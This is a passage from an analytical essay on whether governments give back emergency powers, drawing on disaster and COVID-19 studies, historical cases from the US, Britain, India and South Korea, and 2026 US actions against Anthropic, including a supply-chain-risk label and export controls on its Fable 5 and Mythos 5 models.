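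Natural disasters avoid part of this problem because leaders cannot arrange them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democracy declined with emergencies declared over domestic man-made events, such as unrest, but not with those declared over natural disasters.

If a declaration were enough to weaken democracy, declarations for natural disasters and for man-made emergencies should both weaken it. Peltz's result suggests that a declaration does little damage without a political conflict, but both explanations remain possible. A leader can exaggerate a riot more easily than a flood, so man-made emergencies are more likely to be ones that ambitious leaders wanted. Riots also damage democracy directly. And flood emergencies may give governments weaker powers for a shorter time, which would make them a poor test of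 how stronger powers affect democracy.

Natural disasters may still affect politics in other ways. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, studied island countries from 1950 to 2020, using the unpredictable timing and strength of storms. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in democracy after a storm with the change over the same period in places the storm did not hit. In the year after a storm, a country's score on Polity2, a common scale of democracy and autocracy, fell by about 4%.

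The effect is small, but the study handles reverse causation much better than a simple comparison of countries, since a government's ambitions cannot cause a storm. However, the study does not test emergency law. Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations* quotes Rahman as saying that the decline aligned with disaster aid, which governments can spend with few conditions. Politicians can then buy the support of frightened citizens. Other researchers have found that democracy scores rose briefly after natural disasters, so even the direction of the effect may depend on the countries and the aid they receive.

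### Stronger emergency powers and disaster deaths

Citizens accept emergency powers partly because they expect them to save lives. A study in the journal *Public Choice* tested that expectation using natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. It included only years in which disasters affected at least one person in a thousand.

The researchers gave each country's constitution two scores. The first measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, which depends on who may declare one, on what grounds and with whose approval. The second measures what powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media.

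For a given number of people affected, disasters killed more people where the constitution offered the executive more power. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this pattern. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear overall relationship with deaths, although earthquakes and floods killed more people where declaring one was easy.

According to the study's introduction, basic rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency easily, especially in serious disasters. In the detailed results, however, governments facing serious disasters violated physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture, more where the constitution offered the executive greater powers. Both findings suggest abuse, but they concern different parts of the constitution.

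The researchers interpret their estimates as causal because disasters strike more or less at random. But countries do not get their emergency clauses at random. A country with a history of strongman rule may have both generous emergency clauses and an incompetent rescue service, which would lead to deaths regardless of the clauses. The study adjusts for income, population, region, form of government and the previous year's deaths, which removes some of these differences. It also finds no sign that disaster-prone countries write more generous clauses. This rules out one form of reverse causation, but a country's political history could still influence both its constitution and its rescue services.

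The causal interpretation is also harder to accept because the patterns were much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. If the extra powers caused the deaths, we would expect more deaths where governments formally invoked them. The researchers suggest that governments respond to the powers available to them even without a formal declaration. That is possible, and the estimates for declared emergencies were too imprecise to rule out a difference. But the results would look the same if the constitution only reflected how a country was already governed. The results are better evidence against the claim that strong emergency powers save lives than for the claim that they cause deaths.

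### What governments did during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave most of the world's governments a similar reason for emergency measures at about the same time. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) used the V-Dem Institute's tracking of 144 countries from March to December 2020. Its standards for what counted as a violation came mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets states suspend some rights in an emergency if the measures are proportionate and do not discriminate. A lockdown or a postponed election did not count as a violation in itself. The table gives the number of countries with each type of violation.

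| Type of violation | Countries |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures without a time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend | 11 |
| Widespread abusive enforcement | 6 |

Only 14 countries had no violations. Countries that were less democratic in 2019 generally had more, though many democracies did worse than some autocracies. The media figure probably overstates what the pandemic changed, because coders could not always separate new restrictions from old ones and so considered press freedom in general for some media questions.

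Edgell and colleagues also found that a country's reported deaths in one quarter did not predict its overall violations in the next, although there was some sign of a link with media restrictions. So the severity of the epidemic explains little about which governments went too far, and less than the state of democracy beforehand. This is some evidence, at least for epidemics, against the idea that a severe crisis produces both emergency measures and democratic damage.

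The violations were not associated with fewer reported deaths either. Reported deaths can be unreliable, though, because a government that controls the press can also hide deaths. Media restrictions, however, were associated with fewer reported deaths, which Edgell and colleagues suspect reflects under-reporting.

*Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that derogations, which are formal notices that suspend treaty rights, helped limit abuse in states whose democracy was not already declining, but did not always do so in states where it was. Most states did not use derogations to increase human rights violations. An average across all countries would hide this difference, and the 75% figure may similarly combine emergencies that had no effect on democracy with a smaller number that had a large effect.

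Many violations were also temporary. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) found in *Pandemic Backsliding*, a V-Dem policy brief, that violations tended to come early and declined over time. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports V-Dem figures showing that 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year before. A government that breaks democratic standards for three months has done wrong, but has not necessarily made the country less democratic in the long run.

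### Losing control without a larger state

Edgell and colleagues divide violations into two overlapping groups. Illiberal practices, such as discrimination and police brutality, injure people's dignity and autonomy. Authoritarian practices, such as sidelining the legislature or spreading false information, bear more directly on collective control because they stop people from holding the government to account. Restrictions on the media are both illiberal and authoritarian.

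The practices that weaken accountability were the more common ones in 2020, and they hardly affect the size of the state. Zambia adjourned its parliament indefinitely in July 2020 and did not resume its business until mid-September, which might even have saved money. Turkey's purges included judges, academics and civil servants, so the number of public employees could have fallen while Erdoğan's control over the state grew.

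Most countries kept elections, the main way to remove a government, during the pandemic. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* cites a count of 80 elections that authorities postponed between February 2020 and February 2022, while about twice as many went ahead on schedule. From January to August 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date. Delegating emergency powers therefore does not automatically take control away from the public. Peltz finds that abuse is less likely where a country has an independent high court and an opposition that can investigate the government.

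The extra risk may also be smaller than 75%. If only a third of that association is causal, an emergency raises a 2% yearly risk of decline to 2.5%. A government facing a deadly epidemic could reasonably accept that increase. But while voters who dislike a lasting tax or an unnecessary agency can elect a party that promises to abolish it, an emergency that weakens the courts, the press and the electoral authorities makes it harder to punish a leader for keeping his powers. In the return condition, the leader's use of the power lowers p, so the longer he uses it, the safer it becomes for him to keep it. Lührmann and Rooney add that even if the opposition wins, its leaders have less incentive to restore the old limits while they are trying to secure their own hold on the country.

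## When have emergency powers been given back?

Governments have given back emergency powers after wars and after election defeats, and South Korea's government did so in 2024 after about six hours. Crises therefore do not always work as ratchets, but in most of these cases part of the power survived, either in another law or as a method that a later government could copy.

### American controls after 1945

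During the Second World War, the War Production Board decided which American factories got steel and rubber, and it stopped the manufacture of private cars. The Office of Price Administration capped prices and rationed petrol, sugar and meat.

The production controls ended first. The War Production Board lifted most of its limits on manufacturing in August 1945, when Japan surrendered, and closed that November. Its orders had directed materials to weapons production, so they were no longer needed once the armed forces cancelled their contracts.

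Price controls lasted longer because shortages continued after the fighting ended. Polls in early 1946 found that most Americans wanted to keep the controls, but manufacturers and farmers campaigned against them, and the law was due to expire at the end of June. President Harry Truman vetoed an extension he thought too weak, the controls lapsed, and consumer prices rose by about 6% in July.

Congress then restored a weaker version of the price controls. Livestock farmers kept their cattle off the market until meat ran short, and in October Truman lifted the controls on meat prices. On 5 November voters gave Republicans control of both houses of Congress. Four days later Truman removed nearly all the remaining controls, except those on rents, sugar and rice.

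Producers did at least as much as voters to end price control. A ceiling on the price of beef saved each shopper a little but cost each rancher a lot, so ranchers were better organized than shoppers, and they wanted repeal. Rent control, which saved each tenant a large sum on a single bill, lasted longer.

Governments also remembered how to control prices. Congress authorized controls again during the Korean War, and President Richard Nixon froze wages and prices in August 1971 without a general mobilization.

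### British identity cards

When war broke out in 1939, Britain gave every resident an identity card. If a police officer asked to see the card, its holder had to show it on the spot or take it to a police station within 48 hours.

The Labour government kept wartime identity cards after the war. *Harry Willcock* (2014), an article in a journal of Liberal Party history, gives food rationing and the search for army deserters as two of the reasons. The minister Aneurin Bevan defended the cards as a way to find deserters, although he called them repugnant. In a 1947 speech quoted in Statewatch's *Identity cards in the UK*, he objected to people "being accosted by a policeman" and having to prove who they were. Other departments also found uses for the cards, including conscription, the health service and family allowances, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *The abolition of Identity Cards*.

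In December 1950 a policeman stopped Harry Willcock for speeding and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused to show it and argued in court that the emergency behind the law had passed. The High Court upheld his conviction in June 1951 because, as the case summary *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* explains, the government had declared the war over but had never issued an order ending the law. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, nevertheless criticized the police for asking every driver they stopped for a card.

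The Conservatives won the October 1951 election after promising to "set the people free", and abolished identity cards on 21 February 1952. Food rationing continued until 1954 and conscription until 1960. Both had been official reasons for the cards, but the departments that had called the cards necessary managed without them.

The registration number survived, and the National Health Service later used it, according to *The National Registration Act 1939*, a short online history. Much less remained than the original power, because a number in a patient's file does not give the police authority to stop anyone.

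### India's emergency

In June 1975 an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and cancelled her seat in parliament. Thirteen days later her government declared an emergency, citing "internal disturbance". It detained more than 100,000 people without trial, censored the newspapers and postponed the next election. Parliament, with many opposition members in jail, amended the constitution to stop judges from reviewing the declaration. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not ask a court to free them.

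By then Gandhi was unlikely to be penalized for staying in power, so the return condition predicts that she would have kept the emergency in place. Instead, she called an election in January 1977. Her reasons are disputed, but a common explanation is that censorship had hidden her unpopularity even from her. She lost in March, and her outgoing government revoked the emergency.

The new government set out to make a repeat harder. The 44th Amendment to the constitution, which parliament passed in 1978, made these changes:

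- "Armed rebellion" replaced "internal disturbance" as a ground for an emergency.
- The cabinet must give its advice in writing. In 1975 Gandhi had told her cabinet only after the president had signed.
- Both houses must approve an emergency within one month instead of two, by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and must approve it again every six months.
- The lower house can end an emergency by a simple majority, and a tenth of its members can force a sitting to consider this.
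- The government cannot suspend the right to life and personal liberty.

The fourth change gives Indian legislators more control than American legislators have, because a US president can veto a vote to end an emergency. India has not had a national emergency since 1977.

But the amendment covered only national emergencies, leaving governments other ways to use exceptional powers. Gandhi won the 1980 election, and parliament passed a new law allowing detention without trial that year. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Narendra Modi's government has used formal emergency powers in opposition-governed states. In 2018 and 2019, emergency measures followed by a constitutional change ended Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy. The institute also describes many presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

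### Six hours in Seoul

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly and the election commission. Lawmakers climbed the walls to get past the soldiers and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly demands it, and Yoon did so about six hours after declaring it, according to Reuters' *South Korea's parliament passes revision to rules governing martial law* (2025).

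The law was only part of the reason Yoon gave up his emergency powers. The Israel Democracy Institute also credits the crowds who gathered that night, the parliamentary staff, and some hesitation within the security forces. If the soldiers had sealed the building more quickly, lawmakers might not have been able to hold the vote that Yoon obeyed.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and his rival Lee Jae Myung won an early election. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for bypassing the cabinet and resisting arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). Yoon has also appealed against a life sentence for insurrection, and the ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026). In a third case, an appeals court cut his sentence to 23 years in December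 2026 on a charge of sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

Changing the rules has been harder than punishing Yoon. International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025) reports that in July 2025 lawmakers barred soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without its speaker's approval. A constitutional amendment would have gone further and cancelled any martial law that the Assembly failed to approve within 48 hours. The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* reports that the amendment needed 191 of 286 votes, but an opposition boycott in May 2026 left the Assembly without a quorum. The speaker then abandoned the amendment when the opposition began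 a filibuster.

At present, martial law continues until lawmakers vote to end it, so a president gains by keeping them from meeting. Under the amendment, doing so would have ended martial law after two days. The 2025 law forbids obstructing lawmakers, but it depends on soldiers obeying the law instead of their commander.

South Korea's six hours of martial law in 2024 are a better example of resisting a seizure of power than of reversing a ratchet. *Testing Democratic Resilience*, a post on the legal blog I-CONnect, says that President Yoon's side had planned the declaration as early as October 2023. No real danger had persuaded the public to accept martial law, and it ended too soon for anyone to get used to it or benefit from it.

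### Pandemic restrictions

Restrictions during COVID-19 affected far more people and lasted much longer. The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker combined nine kinds of measure, such as school closures, travel bans and stay-at-home orders, into a stringency index from 0 to 100. India's score reached 100 in late March 2020. Britain's reached about 88 in early 2021 and had fallen below 15 by the end of 2022, when the tracker stopped collecting data.

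The index fell steeply, but it measures the restrictions governments imposed, not their legal power to impose them. During the vaccine rollout, the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, observed that some governments were lifting restrictions but keeping their states of emergency. In the United States, most restrictions on daily life had gone by spring 2022, but the national emergency lasted until April 2023, when President Joe Biden signed a resolution passed by Congress to end it. This was the first time Congress had ended an emergency under the 1976 Act.

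American courts also took back several pandemic powers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a nationwide ban on evictions, a vaccine mandate for 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, as *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) notes. Many state legislatures cut the powers of their health officials, leaving the authority to close a business or a church weaker than before the pandemic, the opposite of a ratchet.

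American federal spending rose from about 21% of GDP in 2019 to about 31% in 2020, and had fallen only to about 23% by 2024. Higher interest payments on the national debt, caused by pandemic borrowing and higher interest rates, made up around half of the remaining increase. An ageing population accounts for some of the rest, so the lasting effect of the pandemic programmes themselves was probably small.

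Governments also loosened some rules during the pandemic. According to an Econlib article (2020), this had not happened in any of the three crises behind Higgs's original argument. The article predicted that some of this deregulation would last, and some has. Congress has repeatedly extended the rules that let Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pay for more remote medical appointments. Patients and doctors who like a looser rule will defend it, just as tenants defend a rent ceiling.

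### The emergency tariffs

In early 2025 President Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law behind most American sanctions, to tax imports from nearly every country. The "reciprocal" tariffs started at 10%, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145%.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power under the Act to "regulate" importation. The majority answered that the Act never mentions tariffs or duties, and that when Congress delegates its tariff power, it does so clearly and with careful limits. Chief Justice John Roberts added that no earlier president had used the Act to impose a tariff in its half century.

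Only three of the six justices, including Roberts, said that a president needs clear permission from Congress for any power of such importance, even under an emergency law. The other three thought that an ordinary reading of the Act was enough to decide the case.

Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that if the court had wrongly upheld the president's claim to the power, Congress would have found it hard to take the power back, because a president would have every reason to veto the law. The model by Howell and colleagues predicts that a court will usually give way to such claims, because refusing would permanently freeze the president's authority. Refusing had less serious consequences here, because other laws still allowed tariffs.

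Trump turned to those laws immediately. He ordered officials to stop collecting the emergency tariffs on the day of the ruling, and a new worldwide tariff of 10% took effect four days later (*Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026). The new tariff was based on a 1974 law that limits such tariffs to 15% and 150 days. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* reports that a trade court found it unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended the decision and the tariff stayed in force until it expired in July. Tariffs on 60 economies then replaced it, because those economies had not effectively banned imports made with forced labour. According to CargoLinked, a customs guide, these tariffs range from 10% to 12.5% and started the moment the previous one ended. Importers have challenged them too, and the trade court heard the case on 30 September.

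An importer may therefore pay roughly what it paid before the ruling, but the president has lost some power. Under the emergency law he raised one tariff rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and to 125% a day later. The law behind the newest tariffs requires an investigation, consultation with the country concerned and published findings, which makes sudden changes harder.

The government has also had to refund tariffs. It collected about $166 billion from some 330,000 importers. Money Talks News' *Importers Have Been Refunded Most of $166 Billion in Unlawful Tariffs* reports that by 2 October it had sent about $126 billion of refunds for payment, but that shoppers who had paid higher prices received nothing directly. The government argues that importers with older claims need individual court orders, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*.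 In November, lawyers for the importers asked the trade court to make repayment automatic, according to Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (2026).

The ruling did not end the emergencies. Trump dropped tariffs on countries that supply oil to Cuba but kept the emergency he had declared to impose them, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reports that the trade court also let him use the 1977 Act to end a duty-free exemption for low-value parcels.

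### What the returned powers had in common

The table compares these six cases with three in which the power lasted for decades. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Visible end to the crisis | Legislature and courts working | Election in prospect | High cost to ordinary people | Organized beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Returned** | | | | | |
| US wartime controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through shortages | Weak, except tenants |
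| British identity cards | Partly | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Police and officials |
| India, 1975–1977 | No | Barely | Only once Gandhi called one | Yes | Ruling party |
| South Korea, 2024 | No real crisis | Yes | Not soon | Yes | President's allies |
| Pandemic restrictions | Gradual | In most democracies | In most democracies | Yes | Few |
| US emergency tariffs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, through prices | Protected producers |
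| **Kept** | | | | | |
| US emergency over Iran | Yes, for the hostages | Yes | Yes | Low | Few |
| New York rent regulation | War yes, shortage no | Yes | Yes | Mainly to landlords | Tenants |
| Egypt, 1981–2012 | Yes, for the assassination | No | No real one | Yes | Security services |

A visible end to the crisis helps less than one might expect. Emergency powers were given back without one in India, South Korea and the tariff case, while the emergency over Iran continued long after the hostages came home. Working institutions are not enough either, since the United States had them and still kept the Iran emergency and New York's rent rules.

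The two groups differ more clearly in how much the powers burdened ordinary people. Every returned power was at least a nuisance to a large part of the population, whereas few Americans notice the sanctions on Iran. Egypt's state of emergency also burdened many people, but Egyptians could not end it through an election or an independent legislature. The cases suggest that a power is most likely to end when it hurts many people and those people can remove or overrule whoever holds it.

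Nine cases cannot establish this, especially since all are well known and their outcomes were known before anyone filled in the table. The role of beneficiaries is also unclear. Tenants seem to have preserved rent control, but the emergency over Iran has lasted without many obvious defenders. A power may not need defenders if it places little burden on the public.

Elections mattered most in Britain and India, where voters replaced the government that held the emergency powers. The 1946 American midterms only hastened the end of controls that were already failing. In South Korea and the tariff case, lawmakers and judges acted without waiting for voters.

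### Do democracies regret their excesses?

The American law professor Geoffrey Stone gives a hopeful account of such corrections in *Perilous Times* (2004), a history of free speech in American wars since 1798. He argues that the United States has repeatedly punished dissent more harshly than the danger justified, then regretted it. Other writers have generalized this into the claim that democracies correct their wartime mistakes.

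The record supports the claim if "correct" means that the worst measures end. The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government. It expired in 1801, and President Thomas Jefferson pardoned those convicted under it. Congress passed a second Sedition Act in 1918 and repealed it soon after the First World War.

Governments have often been very late to repair the harm done under emergency powers. Congress waited until 1988 to apologize for the wartime removal of Japanese Americans and grant $20,000 to each survivor, and by then many had died. The Supreme Court took 74 years to disown *Korematsu*, the decision that had upheld the removal. By then legislators and judges could admit the mistake without giving up anything they thought they needed for the war.

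A harder test is whether regret changes what a government does in the next emergency, and there Stone's view has some support. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States did not imprison Muslim citizens as a group or prosecute people merely for opposing the war in Iraq. But it held foreign suspects at Guantánamo Bay for years without trial and secretly collected Americans' phone records. Governments may learn not to repeat a particular abuse more readily than they learn to limit emergency power in general. India's 44th Amendment, for example, blocked a repeat of the 1975 emergency but left governments other ways to rule by decree.

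A correction can also leave the legal basis for an abuse in place. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918 but kept the Espionage Act of 1917, and prosecutors later used it against Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War. In the summer of 1798, Congress passed both the first Sedition Act and the Alien Enemies Act, which had no expiry date. The Alien Enemies Act lets a president detain and deport citizens of an enemy country. In March 2025 Trump invoked it to deport Venezuelans whom his government accused of belonging to a gang.

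## What emergency powers have governments used against AI companies?

In 2026 the United States government used export controls to force two AI models offline and procurement law to bar their developer from military work. Neither action required a declared emergency, because officials relied on permanent national security laws that they can invoke by determining that a risk exists. But they acted as quickly and secretly as in an emergency, without a new law or a public hearing.

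The record is short, and counting every warning as a new power would exaggerate it. A threat shows what officials think they can do, and using a power shows that they will do it, but neither shows that the power lasts. The ratchet thesis depends on what the government keeps, or what a company still has to do, after the government withdraws a measure.

| Government action | Threat or use | Has it ended? | Residue so far |
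|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order on reporting large training runs | Use | Yes, in January 2025 | None, though the law behind it remains |
| Defense Production Act against Anthropic, February 2026 | Threat | Never carried out | None |
| Supply-chain-risk label on Anthropic, 2026 | Use | One version blocked, one still in force | Not yet testable |
| Licence requirement for two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Use | Yes, after 18 days | Private conditions and a precedent |
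| Government review of new models, from June 2026 | Voluntary, with an implied threat | No | Not yet testable |
| More export controls, October 2026 | Threat | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### A reporting rule that lasted fifteen months

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on directing industry, to make companies report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. No model known at the time had exceeded that threshold. Developers had to describe their training plans, safety test results and measures to protect the finished model from theft. The order's section on cloud companies with foreign customers relied instead on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015.

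President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), as he had promised in his campaign. Like the British identity cards, this is a clear case of a power ending after an election. It was easy to end because Biden had acted without Congress, so Trump could revoke the order with a signature.

A later president could restore the reporting rule just as easily, since the Defense Production Act still exists. But presidents had the same power under the Act before 2023, so the order did not add to the government's legal power.

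### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The next dispute began over a contract in which the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. It is unclear whether a president can use the Act to make a company remove restrictions from its product.

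Hegseth did not carry out that threat. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both announced their orders on social media, and neither cited a law, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out three days later in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.

Compelling a company to supply a product implies that the product is indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a supply-chain risk. Officials seem to have chosen their legal tools for leverage, though the Pentagon later persuaded one court that it had a genuine security concern.

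The Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so two sets of judges reviewed the label. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not receive one of the determinations, dated 3 March, until 19 March. On 26 March, a federal judge in California blocked the label under one of the laws. That summer, a judge there found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

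In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the second law, although the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Defense Department reviewed the label and reaffirmed it in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

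On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the department considered necessary and covered by its contract. The majority held that a supply-chain risk depends on a company's actions rather than its reasons, though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions.

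Under the ruling, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work, but Anthropic is not barred from the rest of the government. Any customer can stop buying a product, so the restriction on contractors is the only real exercise of power over other companies.

A future defense secretary could use the same reasoning to describe almost any leading AI developer as a supply-chain risk, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Justice Jackson compared this kind of precedent to a loaded weapon. The ruling may not stand, because Anthropic said afterward that it was considering further review. The case is also an imperfect example of a crisis ratchet, since it began with a disagreement over contract terms and not with an emergency.

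### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The June 2026 case is a better test because officials did claim an urgent danger. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things:

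- Develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government.

Trump added a disclaimer that nothing in this part of the order authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and another section preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. An official who wanted to restrict a model could therefore look to those laws for authority. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, warned on 8 June that the order relied on broad executive discretion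 and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected customers could use Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access either, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

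The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic's older models stayed online. The law firm describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

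The government said it was concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Officials mostly blamed the company's response. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

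Anthropic answered that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written explanation. It also said that other publicly available models could do the same things, and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported this view in an open letter.

The public cannot settle the disagreement because the government disclosed no specific threat. Both accounts could be true, since a company can respond badly to a minor problem. The export controls were a safety measure if the model was uniquely dangerous, but a punishment if officials acted mainly because of the company's attitude. In the second case, almost any future disagreement could be grounds for another punishment.

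The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the approved users as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained offline. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the remaining controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

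Lutnick said in his final letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would stay confined to approved American organizations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers cannot tell what the government would expect of them.

These remaining conditions make the episode look like a small ratchet. The government took a sweeping power, gave most of it back within three weeks and kept something it had not had before. But the gain may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had already agreed to give the Commerce Department access to its major models before and after release, and had restricted access to Mythos 5 before the order. The June order added only what the new promises require beyond that earlier cooperation, which outsiders cannot measure without seeing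 the full terms.

### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department normally publishes a list of the goods and technologies that need an export licence. An "is informed" letter instead tells a single company, in confidence, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a letter like this one when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. In Mayer Brown's view, the second concern had a factual basis, but there was no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person in the world.

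The bigger dispute is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under a rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology, such as a secret design, to a foreigner inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's country. But the rule applies only if somebody "releases" the technology, and Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model itself.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating such access as a release stretches the term considerably. The department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology was not a release. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that using software remotely was not an export. The opinions were still on the department's website in June.

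The government's best reply is that a model's answers might reveal the technology behind it through distillation, in which somebody sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers copy its models this way. But the export rules already deal with a similar problem. They do not treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that customers run as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

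The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone make a controlled product. This avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such product.

Members of Congress have also proposed a Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department needs more authority. That reading is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has.

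Declaring an emergency might not have helped the government. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is the legal basis for most American sanctions, covers more kinds of transactions than the export rules do, and officials have used it to restrict cloud services to Russia. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from the Act, and a model's answers arguably qualify. This may be one reason officials preferred a permanent law.

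The export statute that preceded the 2018 Act lapsed in August 2001, and presidents kept the export regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. The 2018 Act gave the regulations a permanent basis. The authority Lutnick used had therefore already moved from emergency powers into ordinary law, much as the British and French terrorism powers did.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, challenged the June order in court on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling four months earlier gave the company some reason for hope, since the justices had refused to find a major new power in an old trade law. But the department withdrew the order a week after the suit began, and courts often have no reason to rule on the lawfulness of an order that no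 longer applies.

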